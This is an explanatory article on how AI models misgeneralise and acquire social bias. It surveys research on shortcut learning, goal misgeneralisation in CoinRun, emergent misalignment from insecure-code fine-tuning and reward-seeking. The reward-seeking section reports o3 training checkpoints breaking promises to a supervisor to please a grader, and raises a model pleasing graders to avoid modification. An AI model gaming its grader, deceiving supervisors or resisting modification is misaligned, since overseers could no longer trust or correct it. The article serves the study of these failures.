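$$\text{gap} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{28}\sum_{c}\big(\text{accuracy}_{c,\text{men}} - \text{accuracy}_{c,\text{women}}\big)^2}$$

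| Further rounds | Human text only | Same model, continued openings | Same model, three examples | Fresh start, continued openings | Fresh start, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 15.4 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 12.4 | 15.9 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 12.6 | 20.4 | 13.9 | 18.3 | 19.7 |
| 5 | not given | 19.4 | 13.5 | 17.9 | 18.9 |

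The gap widened in the first round of all four experiments with synthetic text but not in the control, so repeated training alone does not explain the increase. The evidence that bias builds up from round to round is weaker. After the first round, the gap grew noticeably in two experiments, hardly changed in a third and shrank in the fourth. Proskurina and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures, so some of the differences may be chance variation between training runs.

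In the experiment where the gap shrank, its return to 13.5 does not show that the model had recovered, because the model had become worse at the task. Its accuracy at choosing professions fell from 80% to 72%, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell to about the level of guessing.

The gender gap grew for some professions and shrank for others. When the same model kept training on continued openings, its gap in recognising nurses grew from 9 to 43 percentage points in favour of women, and its gap for professors grew from 22 to 31 points in favour of men. For interior designers, the gap in favour of women fell from 30 points to 21.

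Other measures of bias gave different results in the same experiment. The score on SoFA, which measures how much a model's probabilities vary between groups in stereotyped sentences, doubled from 0.51 to 1.02. On CrowS-Pairs, which compares stereotypical sentences with slightly altered versions, the model preferred the stereotype in 57.8% of pairs at the start and 55.6% at the end, with no steady trend in between.

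Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias gets worse before a model's general abilities do. The first round of that experiment supports them, since the gap grew by 2.7 points while the MMLU score barely changed. Later rounds are harder to interpret. By the fourth round, the MMLU score had fallen from 42% to 34%, but it had also fallen to 35% in the control, so most of the decline probably came from repeated training on a narrow set of biographies. The researchers also point out that the model became steadily better at predicting text, but they measured this on each round's own training data, so the model may have improved only at predicting its own style of writing.

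## How does a model misgeneralise from data it fits well?

A model can fit its training data and pass a test on held-out examples, yet still have learned the wrong rule. This happens when several rules give the same answers on the developer's data, so neither training nor testing can distinguish between them.

### Equally good rules

Let $\mathcal F$ be the set of functions that a training method can produce, and let $R(f)$ be the average loss of function $f$ on new examples from the same source as the training data. For some small tolerance $\varepsilon$, the functions that do nearly as well as the best one are

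$$\mathcal F^* = \Big\{ f \in \mathcal F : R(f) \le \min_{g \in \mathcal F} R(g) + \varepsilon \Big\}.$$

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training method underspecified if it could return many functions that fit the data well. These functions can disagree on inputs from outside the training distribution, and the method's inductive biases and chance determine which one the developer gets.

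D'Amour and colleagues give the example of an epidemic forecast. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the rate at which an infected person infects others and $D$ is the number of days they stay infectious. Only this difference can be estimated from early case counts. If it is 0.2 per day, the true values could be $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$, with 30% of the population infected at the peak, or $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$, with less than 5% infected at the peak. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to early cases, its forecast depended on the starting value of $D$ used in the fitting.

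Neural networks have the same problem. The researchers trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. Accuracy on ordinary test photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

Chance can also affect how far a model relies on stereotypes. D'Amour and colleagues produced 100 versions of the language model BERT that judged how similar two sentences were. All the versions matched human ratings about equally well. The researchers then checked whether each version rated a sentence about someone in a given occupation, such as a doctor, as closer to the same sentence about a man or about a woman. The correlation between these ratings and women's share of US jobs in each occupation ranged from 0.3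 to 0.7, depending on the version. A developer who trained one version and checked only its accuracy would not know how strongly it relied on gender.

In other cases, the data favour the wrong rule. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they considered cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photographs didn't show, so the most accurate classifier for those photographs would have to use the ink. The hospital cue in the pneumonia data also carried real information about a patient's risk.

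Retraining with different seeds can help separate these causes. If the resulting models fail in different ways, the method is underspecified. If they all fail in the same way, the cause may be the data, or the learning method may strongly favour one of several rules that fit the data.

### Shortcuts and simple rules

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes shortcuts from overfitting. An overfitted model fails on held-out data from the same source as its training data, while a model that has learned a shortcut does well on that data and fails only under different conditions.

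A small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have used shape, location or, because the moons were smaller, the number of white pixels. It used location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere.

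This shortcut was available because the dataset tied each shape to particular places. The network was also "fully connected", with separate weights for every pixel, which made location easy to use. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same weights all over the image, could not have taken this shortcut.

Learning methods also tend to favour simple rules, which is known as simplicity bias. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied it in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* by training networks on pairs of joined pictures. One class combined a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car, and the other a handwritten 1 with a photograph of a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class. When the researchers replaced the digit with one from a random image, the networks did no better than chance. Replacing the vehicle made no difference,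 so the networks had ignored it.

Another test used artificial data in which the simplest feature could classify at most 95% of the examples correctly, while each of the others could classify all of them. A feature counted as simpler if the boundary separating the classes needed fewer straight pieces. The networks relied only on the simplest feature even though the data favoured the others, so this failure came from the learning method.

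Simplicity bias this extreme may not be inevitable. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) re-examined the digits and vehicles and found that networks could respond to the vehicles when the analysis focused on the networks' highest-ranked components. Simplicity bias can also matter when there is no obvious shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that the bias can harm a group whose examples are more complex for the model, even when the data is balanced.

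### Waterbirds

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built Waterbirds, a dataset to measure how much a model relies on a picture's background. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted 95% of the waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, onto pictures of water and 95% of the landbirds onto pictures of land.

| Group | Training images | A rule that reads only the background |
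|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | always right |
| Landbird on water | 184 | always wrong |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | always wrong |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | always right |

*Mind the GAP* (2024) and *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) give the same counts, which add up to the 4,795 images that Sagawa and colleagues report. A rule that uses only the background would classify $3{,}498 + 1{,}057 = 4{,}555$ of them (95.0%) correctly and misclassify all 240 images in the other two groups.

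With standard training, a network classified every training image correctly, including those 240. On new images, its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was only 60.0%. (The average gives each group its share of the training data, so the small groups hardly affect it.)

The network was not relying on the background alone, since 60% is well above zero, but it may have started out close to doing so. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, worst-group accuracy was 7.1% on the training images and 6.7% on new ones. Full training raised it to 100% on the training images but only 60% on new ones, which suggests that the network had memorised many of the exceptions. Training that targets the worst group can improve accuracy on new images from that group.

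*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) points out that the benchmark also mislabels three landbird species as waterbirds. Some answers that counted as mistakes may therefore have been correct.

The pasted backgrounds are a deliberate dataset bias, but they did not force the network to use the shortcut. Apart from the mislabelled species, a rule based on the birds would have fitted every image. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a theory of when a learner will switch to such a rule. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels, which includes a description of the rule itself. The learner picks the rule $p$ that minimises

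$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits it takes to describe the rule, $N$ is the number of examples, and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per label needed to correct the rule's predictions.

Based on the Waterbirds counts, specifying the labels when only the background is known takes about 0.24 bits per image, or about 1,170 bits in total. According to this theory, the learner would choose a perfect rule based on the birds only if that rule took less than 1,170 bits more to describe than the background rule. With ten times as many images in the same proportions, the limit would rise to 11,700 bits. More data can therefore help a learner abandon a shortcut, if the data contain enough exceptions to it.

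More data can also have the opposite effect. With enough examples, a model can benefit from learning complicated cues that reveal where each example came from, and these cues may fail on data from other sources. Marty and colleagues tested both predictions on images that each contained a coloured digit and a watermark. The networks switched between features as the theory predicted.

### Skilled pursuit of the wrong goal

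A system that takes actions can fail by becoming incompetent or by competently doing the wrong thing. Shah and colleagues illustrated both in their 2022 paper on goal misgeneralisation, using an agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training strengthens those that earn rewards. The agent earned rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and it had learned to follow an expert around them.

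When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which was a failure of capability. They then replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent skilfully followed the bot past the obstacles and collected one penalty after another. This was goal misgeneralisation, because the agent still had the skills for the intended task but behaved as if its goal were to follow its partner. It did worse than an agent moving at random, which would usually have scored about zero.

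The best-known example comes from Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and its only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. It trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels, so it could not succeed by memorising a route. But the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same reward. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the hazards but usually went past the coin to the end of the level.

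Langosco and colleagues then trained new agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. When just 2% of levels were randomised, the agents went for the coin much more reliably, and larger shares helped further. The agent trained without any randomised levels still missed the coin less often than it would have if the coin were invisible, so it had not learned to ignore coins completely.

The agent consisted of an "actor" that chose its moves and a "critic" that estimated future rewards to guide the actor's training. The critic gave high estimates near the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall passable. The actor went through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor had apparently learned to go right and the critic to value the wall, even though both were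 trained on the same levels.

The fixed position of the coin was a dataset bias, because the training levels did not represent the levels that the agent would face later. Several goals were consistent with the training levels, and the learning method's tendencies determined which one the agent learned. Langosco and colleagues showed such a tendency directly in a maze experiment. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had generalised by colour instead of shape, although nothing in its training had favoured either choice.

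### Rare exceptions

Some tasks need more than the 2% that helped in CoinRun. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, 2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was usually in the top left corner. With standard training, the mouse kept favouring the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10% of the training mazes. In another task, where the cheese was usually on a dish, moving it off the dish in about 1% of the mazes was enough.

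The mathematics shows why rare exceptions may have no effect. Suppose scores range from 0 to 1, and going to the corner is a mistake in a share $\alpha$ of the training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses nothing in the other mazes, so its average score is at most $\alpha$ below the best possible. If training stops once the average is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, this mouse is good enough for training to stop. The theorem shows only that standard training can produce such a mouse.

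Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore looked at each mouse's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible score in a particular maze. If $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected score of a mouse with behaviour $\pi$ in maze $\theta$, its regret is

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

Minimax-regret training looks for the behaviour whose largest regret is as small as possible:

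$$\min_\pi \max_\theta \, G(\pi;\theta)$$

A mouse that always goes to the corner has high regret in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, even if those mazes are rare. A program that selects high-regret mazes for training will keep choosing these mazes until the mouse learns to look for the cheese. The researchers proved that ideal training of this kind prevents goal misgeneralisation in any mix of the mazes available to the program.

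All the regret-based methods worked in the corner task when 1% of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere. They could fail when such mazes were rarer, because the program had too few to choose from. In a harder task with keys and chests, one regret-based method did worse than standard training because it estimated the best possible score incorrectly. The approach also requires correct rewards in the rare cases, which developers may not have.

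### Narrow training with broad effects

A language model can pick up an unintended rule from a few examples. In 2022, Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten examples of a dialogue in which a computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then works out a sum. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, Gopher's first response was "What's 6?" Every example had two unknowns, so the examples didn't show that the computer should answer immediately when there are none.

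In a more serious case, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models (trained them further on a small dataset) to write insecure code. The models then also gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) cites later studies that produced the effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice or even on unpopular aesthetic preferences.

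Examples of insecure code fit both "write insecure code" and "behave badly in general". They don't show how the model should answer a question about health or money, so the learner's inductive bias matters again. Li and colleagues cite Soligo and colleagues, who argue that broad misalignment is easier to produce than misalignment confined to one task. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules on one such fine-tuning dataset and found no strong example of a model that fitted the narrow data equally well but behaved better elsewhere.

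One explanation is that the model learns about malicious characters in pre-training, its first stage of training on a large collection of text, and fine-tuning then makes it behave more like them. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on harmful data strengthened internal features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. By adjusting single features, they could make well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, or make misaligned models behave almost normally. They also searched a million web documents from a pre-training collection for text related to these features, and found many stories about villains and domination.

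Before fine-tuning, Li and colleagues measured how close 822 prompts were to the fine-tuning data in the model's internal representation. After fine-tuning, the models tended to give more evil answers to the closer prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73. Models that were simply told to play an evil character did not show this pattern. Li and colleagues therefore reject the idea that fine-tuning switches the whole model to an evil persona.

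Training examples written as advice caused more misalignment than the same content written as code, and changing the format reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. Li and colleagues also identified the direction in a model's internal activity associated with misalignment after training on insecure code. Removing that direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made that model more misaligned.

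The correlation is probably weaker for individual prompts, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the layer with the strongest result. But their findings are good evidence that the model does not adopt a single persona on every prompt. The features that Vetter and colleagues found could still contribute, perhaps mostly on prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data.

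### Pleasing the grader

Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, with an automatic grader scoring each answer. A model can earn high scores by doing what the developers want or by working out what the grader will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model looks the same as one that follows their intentions.

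To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In the first set, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the second set, these preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

The researchers applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a training run that included no safety training. An earlier version broke its promise 40% of the time when it had read that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time when it had read that the grader rewarded honesty. For the later version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the effect of the model's beliefs about the grader grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

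For the earlier version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading about honesty had its own effect. Comparing the two copies should largely cancel this out. In 14 coding tests, the models also increasingly adopted the style they believed the grader preferred. These results are good evidence that reward-seeking grew during this training run, but they do not show how the released o3, which had safety training, would behave.

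More varied training helped in CoinRun because always going right fails when the coin is somewhere else. It may not help against reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader rewards will score well on every training task. If the grader is always right, this model scores just as well as one that follows the developers' intentions. A grader that makes mistakes produces flawed proxy labels, and training then favours the model that learns to exploit those mistakes.

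### Does the behaviour reveal a goal?

Most of this evidence concerns behaviour, which does not by itself show that a system has a goal. The CoinRun agent may have been trying to reach the end of the level, or it may have learned a set of reactions, such as "move right unless something is in the way". Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other goals might explain its behaviour, although the passable wall is evidence that it was not heading for the wall.

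They proposed a formal test that compares two explanations of a path $\tau$ through an environment. One is that the path came from an agent pursuing some reward $R$, and the other is that it came from a "device" $d$ that follows fixed reactions:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here $\eta$ is the analyst's prior probability for each goal or device. A system has misgeneralised its goal if, in the new environment, $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average and the system earns little reward.

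In a small grid, the test gave a probability of more than 99.9% that a path to the goal's old location came from an agent, and 7% for a random path. But the researchers scripted these paths, so the test has not shown that a trained network has a goal. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and its result depends on which goals the analyst considers likely. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also notes that the definition does not formally specify what counts as low reward.

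Shah and colleagues avoid part of this problem by defining goals through behaviour. They say a system has a goal in some setting if it performs the corresponding task well there, whether or not it represents the goal internally. This definition is enough to describe what the CoinRun agent did, but it is a weaker basis for predicting what the agent would do in a very different setting, where a goal and a set of reactions could lead to different behaviour.

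The experiment on o3 goes further, because changing what the models believed also changed their behaviour. Fixed reactions that ignored the grader would not produce this result. But the experiment does not show why the models followed the grader's preferences. A model might value approval for its own sake, or seek it to avoid modification and so protect some other goal. Højmark and colleagues point out that the second kind of model would have no reason to keep pleasing graders once they could no longer affect what it cared about.

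## How do language models acquire social bias during training?

Language models seem to pick up most of their stereotypes early in pre-training, the first stage of training. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tested more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. Most came from OLMo 2 and Pythia, two model families whose developers had published checkpoints. The OLMo 2 checkpoints also covered a shorter "mid-training" stage and then post-training, in which a model imitates example answers, learns to favour better answers over worse ones and earns rewards for answers that a program can check.

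### When stereotypes appear

Early checkpoints cannot answer questions reliably. Yahia and colleagues therefore measured which of two similar sentences a model considers more probable, such as "Old people can't learn new tricks" and the same sentence about young people. For $N$ pairs, each with a stereotypical sentence $x_i^{s}$ and a contrasting sentence $x_i^{a}$, the bias score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\!\left[\frac{\log P(x_i^{s})}{\text{bytes}(x_i^{s})} > \frac{\log P(x_i^{a})}{\text{bytes}(x_i^{a})}\right].$$

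This measure is the share of pairs in which the model favours the stereotype. Dividing by the length in bytes stops longer sentences from losing just because of their length. The researchers used 1,677 pairs from a revised version of CrowS-Pairs and 2,106 from a similar test, StereoSet.

In OLMo 2 1B, which has about a billion parameters, the CrowS-Pairs score rose most sharply during the first 6.8% of pre-training, then stayed fairly stable, even through post-training. In a separate run with closely spaced checkpoints, the score was 46.1% before any training, 55.9% after 10,000 steps and 57.7% after 20,000.

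The untrained model scored 20.7% on religion and 56.9% on gender. These differences must come from the sentences, so a score of 50% does not reliably indicate neutrality. The change from these initial scores is more informative. After 20,000 training steps, the religion score had doubled to 41.4% and the gender score had risen to 63.4%.

The model's general command of language improved over the same period, and its bias score rose almost in step. Two quantities that both rise early in training will be correlated whatever the cause, so Yahia and colleagues also looked for the stereotypes in the training text. One of their pairs describes Italy as full of either "lazy" or "diligent" people. Let $u$ be the word for the group, and $v_s$ and $v_a$ the stereotypical and contrasting descriptions. Write $c(v)$ for the number of times a description occurs in the text and $c(u,v)$ for the number of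 times $u$ occurs within 40 words of it. Apart from a small correction for rare words, the measure is

$$\Delta = \log_2 \frac{c(u,v_s)}{c(v_s)} - \log_2 \frac{c(u,v_a)}{c(v_a)}.$$

Suppose "lazy" occurs 20,000 times, with "Italy" nearby 40 times, and "diligent" occurs 5,000 times, with "Italy" nearby 5 times. The rates are 0.002 and 0.001, so $\Delta = 1$, and the text links Italy to "lazy" twice as strongly as to "diligent".

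At each checkpoint, the researchers tested whether the model favoured the stereotype more in pairs with a higher $\Delta$, after adjusting for sentence length and how common the words were. They found no link before training, but from step 2,000 onwards it was positive and statistically significant on both tests, for both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B. This is good evidence that models learn stereotypes from the same word patterns they learn language from. The counts don't show whether the text endorsed a stereotype, since a sentence denying that Italians are lazy also puts the two words together.

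### Seeds and data recipes

Yahia and colleagues compared ten Pythia models that differed only in their random seed. All ten acquired bias early in training. Their final overall CrowS-Pairs scores were within 3.94 percentage points of each other, but their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by up to 19.44 points. The researchers conclude that an overall score can hide much larger differences in particular biases.

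However, only 72 of the 1,677 pairs concern physical appearance, so a spread of 19.44 points amounts to 14 pairs. If all pairs were equally sensitive to the seed and varied independently, a score based on 72 pairs would vary $\sqrt{1677/72}$, or 4.8, times as much as one based on all of them. The actual ratio was 4.9, so the small number of pairs could account for all of the extra variation. Choosing a seed by its score would not be a dependable remedy, because the seeds that scored closest to 50% on one test were not the closest on the other.

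The researchers also compared 25 models trained on different selections of text. Removing Reddit posts brought gender scores closer to 50% on both tests but moved race scores in opposite directions. Mixing two collections, Dolma and DCLM, had no consistent effect. The StereoSet score was 61.0% with Dolma alone, 61.9% with DCLM alone and 63.5% with a mixture that was three-quarters DCLM. Keeping only the top 10% of documents ranked by a quality filter raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points for one collection and lowered it by 1.85 for another.

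Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the comparison used one model per recipe. CrowS-Pairs scores had a standard deviation of 1.21 points across the ten seeds, so two runs on identical data would typically differ by a point or two. The fall of 1.85 points is within that range, but the rise of 3.70 is less likely to be chance. This is only a rough guide, because the seeds were tested on a smaller model. Still, no simple change to the mixture reliably lowered every kind of bias in the experiment.

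### What post-training leaves in place

To find out whether post-training changes how a model produces a stereotype, Yahia and colleagues used activation patching. Activations are the numbers that a network calculates on the way to its output. The method has three steps:

1. Run the model on a pair of sentences and save its activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the word for the group, such as "Italy", which weakens the stereotype.
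3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved activations at one word and one layer, and see how much of the original preference returns.

Let $L$ be the average difference between the log-probabilities of the stereotypical and contrasting sentences, adjusted for length. The share of the preference that returns is

$$\frac{L_{\text{restored}} - L_{\text{noisy}}}{L_{\text{original}} - L_{\text{noisy}}}.$$

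If noise lowers the preference from 0.30 to 0.10 and restoring one activation raises it to 0.25, that activation recovers 75% of the lost preference.

The researchers did this with small versions of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, before and after post-training. In each family, the same words and layers mattered at both stages. They then transplanted activations between the earlier and later models, in both directions, and this restored the preference about as well as a model's own activations did. Post-training evidently preserved much of the mechanism behind the stereotypes.

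It did change the strength of some stereotyped preferences. Those about professions grew by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5 but shrank by 8.9% in Llama 3.2. Those about race shrank slightly in all three models.

Yahia and colleagues' evidence is too limited to support their conclusion that effective debiasing requires changes during pre-training. Their patching experiments used models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and measured the probability the models assigned to ready-made sentences. A company could train a model to treat job applicants more equally without changing which of two such sentences the model assigns a higher probability.

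### How post-training can add a preference

Post-training can also turn a slight preference among raters into a strong one in the model. In a common method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and a "reward model" learns to predict their choices. If it gives answers $a$ and $b$ the rewards $r_a$ and $r_b$, it predicts that people will prefer $a$ with probability

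$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}.$$

The language model then learns to write answers that earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If $\pi_0(y)$ was the probability of answer $y$ before this stage, the ideal result of the training is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where a smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty.

Suppose a language model makes half the nurses in its stories women. When two stories are equally good, raters choose the one with a female nurse 55% of the time. The reward model learns a difference in reward of $\ln(55/45)$, or about 0.2. With $\beta = 1$, the language model then makes 55% of its nurses women, matching the raters. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds rise by a factor of $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, and 88% of the nurses are women. The reward model has learned the raters' preference accurately, so the exaggeration comes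 from optimising too strongly for a small difference in reward.

Human feedback can reduce bias or introduce new bias that depends on who the raters are, as Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) note in *Position*, a paper arguing that researchers should study how training produces a model's behaviour. Whether feedback reduces or adds bias depends on what the raters prefer.

### Biases that direct questions miss

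Post-training can also make bias harder to find. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) compares language models to people who sincerely reject prejudice but still make biased judgements. It cites a 2024 study in *Nature* by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, which gave several widely used models the same content in African-American English and in Standard American English. The models gave positive answers when asked directly about African Americans, but they were more likely to assign speakers of African-American English to lower-status jobs, convict them of crimes and sentence them to death.

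The prompts did not mention race, so the dialect was the only cue. That makes the result strong evidence of covert bias in the models of the time.

*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, a 2025 paper by Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues, describes the same pattern. Marin-Llobet and colleagues attribute it to what post-training rewards. If raters mark down openly prejudiced answers, a model can get higher ratings by changing what it says about a group when asked, even if the association still affects its other decisions. They report that this training has reduced overt bias but does not appear to have affected covert bias.

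This explanation fits the activation-patching results, in which post-training also left associations largely intact. But the two kinds of experiment used different models and measured different things, and nobody has yet traced a particular covert judgement to an association that survived post-training in the same model.

### The hiring game

Models can also develop biases about groups that do not exist. Wu and colleagues, at Princeton and the University of Chicago, adapted a game that psychologists had used to study how people form stereotypes. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022) had earlier explained, in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*, how false beliefs about groups can arise when people stick with choices that have worked.

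In the game, the mayor of a fictional city asks the player to fill jobs such as doctor, lawyer, childcare aide and janitor. Each of the 40 rounds has one vacancy and four applicants, one from each of four invented groups (the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki). The player hires one of them, learns immediately whether the hire succeeded and tries to make as many successful hires as possible. The player doesn't know that every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job.

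Wu and colleagues sorted the jobs into four classes, according to how much warmth and competence people associate with them. Let $p_{gj}$ be the share of group $g$'s hires that went to class $j$. For each game, the stratification index is

$$2 + \frac{1}{4}\sum_{g}\sum_{j} p_{gj}\log_2 p_{gj}.$$

The index is 0 if every group is spread evenly over the four job classes and 2 if each group holds jobs in only one class. Random hiring scores about 0.25 because 40 hires are rarely spread perfectly evenly.

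| Player | Average stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random hiring | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning step by step | 0.89 |
| Average of the leading models tested | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Most of the leading models separated the groups much more than people did, but Qwen's score was not clearly different from people's. Yildirim (2026), in *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On*, reports that 15 models were tested. Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem* lists GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash as the newest, and reports that newer models separated the groups more strongly than older ones.

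Wu and colleagues tested whether the models already associated names such as "Tufa" with certain jobs by measuring how much each group's jobs changed from one game to the next, on a scale where 0 means no change. The average was 0.52 for the models and 0.47 for people, so most of the patterns formed anew in each game. Claude Sonnet 4 scored only 0.30 when answering directly, so some of its very high stratification may have come from an existing preference for certain names or positions in the list.

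### How too little exploration creates a bias

Every hire in the game fills a job and gives the player information about a group. A player who keeps choosing whatever worked before learns nothing about the alternatives.

Suppose a player estimates a group's chance of success as a doctor by $(s+1)/(s+f+2)$, where $s$ and $f$ are the numbers of successes and failures so far. The estimate starts at 1/2 for every group. The player happens to hire a Tufa first. That doctor succeeds, which raises the estimate for the Tufa to 2/3, so the player hires another Tufa. After two successes, a failure only lowers the estimate to 3/5, still above 1/2, so the player keeps hiring Tufa doctors and never finds out that the other groups are just as good.

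The police patrols in the urn model had a similar problem, because they recorded crime only where they went. In the hiring game, though, sticking with one group doesn't lower the player's score, because any way of assigning the jobs leads to 36 successes in 40 rounds on average. A model that assigns all the Tufa to medicine and all the Weki to cleaning is doing as well as possible at the task it was given, which did not mention equal access to jobs.

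The same habit also causes errors when groups really differ. In another version, each group had a 90% chance of success in its best class of job and a 75% chance in its worst. After 40 rounds, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the best group for a job only 26.3% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Doubling the number of rounds did not help. In both versions, the models explored too little to find out whether the groups differed.

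More capable models generally stratified more. Claude Sonnet 4's index was over eight times that of the older Claude 3 Haiku when both answered directly. Wu and colleagues suggest that better models infer more precisely from past results, and so act sooner on a lucky start. But the comparison implies that Haiku scored no higher than random hiring. Haiku may have scored low only because it ignored the results, which would not make its hiring fair.

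The researchers tried several ways to weaken the effect:

- **More randomness:** raising the temperature to 1.5 made little difference.
- **Harder jobs:** lowering every applicant's chance of success to 10% led to more exploration and less stratification, though not equally in all models.
- **More information:** in a version about resettling refugees, adding age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average, while adding hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42.
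- **A different goal:** instructions to be fair helped somewhat, but making diversity part of the goal brought almost every model below the level of random hiring.

The effect could be weaker in practice because real applications contain much more than a group label and employers take months to learn whether a hire has worked out. However, the resettlement experiment and a similar one on assigning military conscripts produced strong stratification without any points to win, so the result does not depend on one game.

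A model's parameters do not change while it plays, so it acquires this bias during use rather than during training. However, training presumably gave it the tendency to generalise from a few results.

### Do models mirror their data?

Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that models amplify human biases and produce new ones, contrary to the common view that they merely reflect their training data. They also argue that cleaner data will probably not be enough to fix these biases.

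There is direct evidence that language models reproduce the biases in their training text. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) reports that when researchers fine-tuned models on tweets by American political partisans, the models took on the biases in the tweets. Because the researchers chose the text, this is better evidence of cause than a correlation. The link that Yahia and colleagues found between word patterns and stereotypes also supports this explanation, but like the straight-line fit to LAION's data, it can't rule out amplification.

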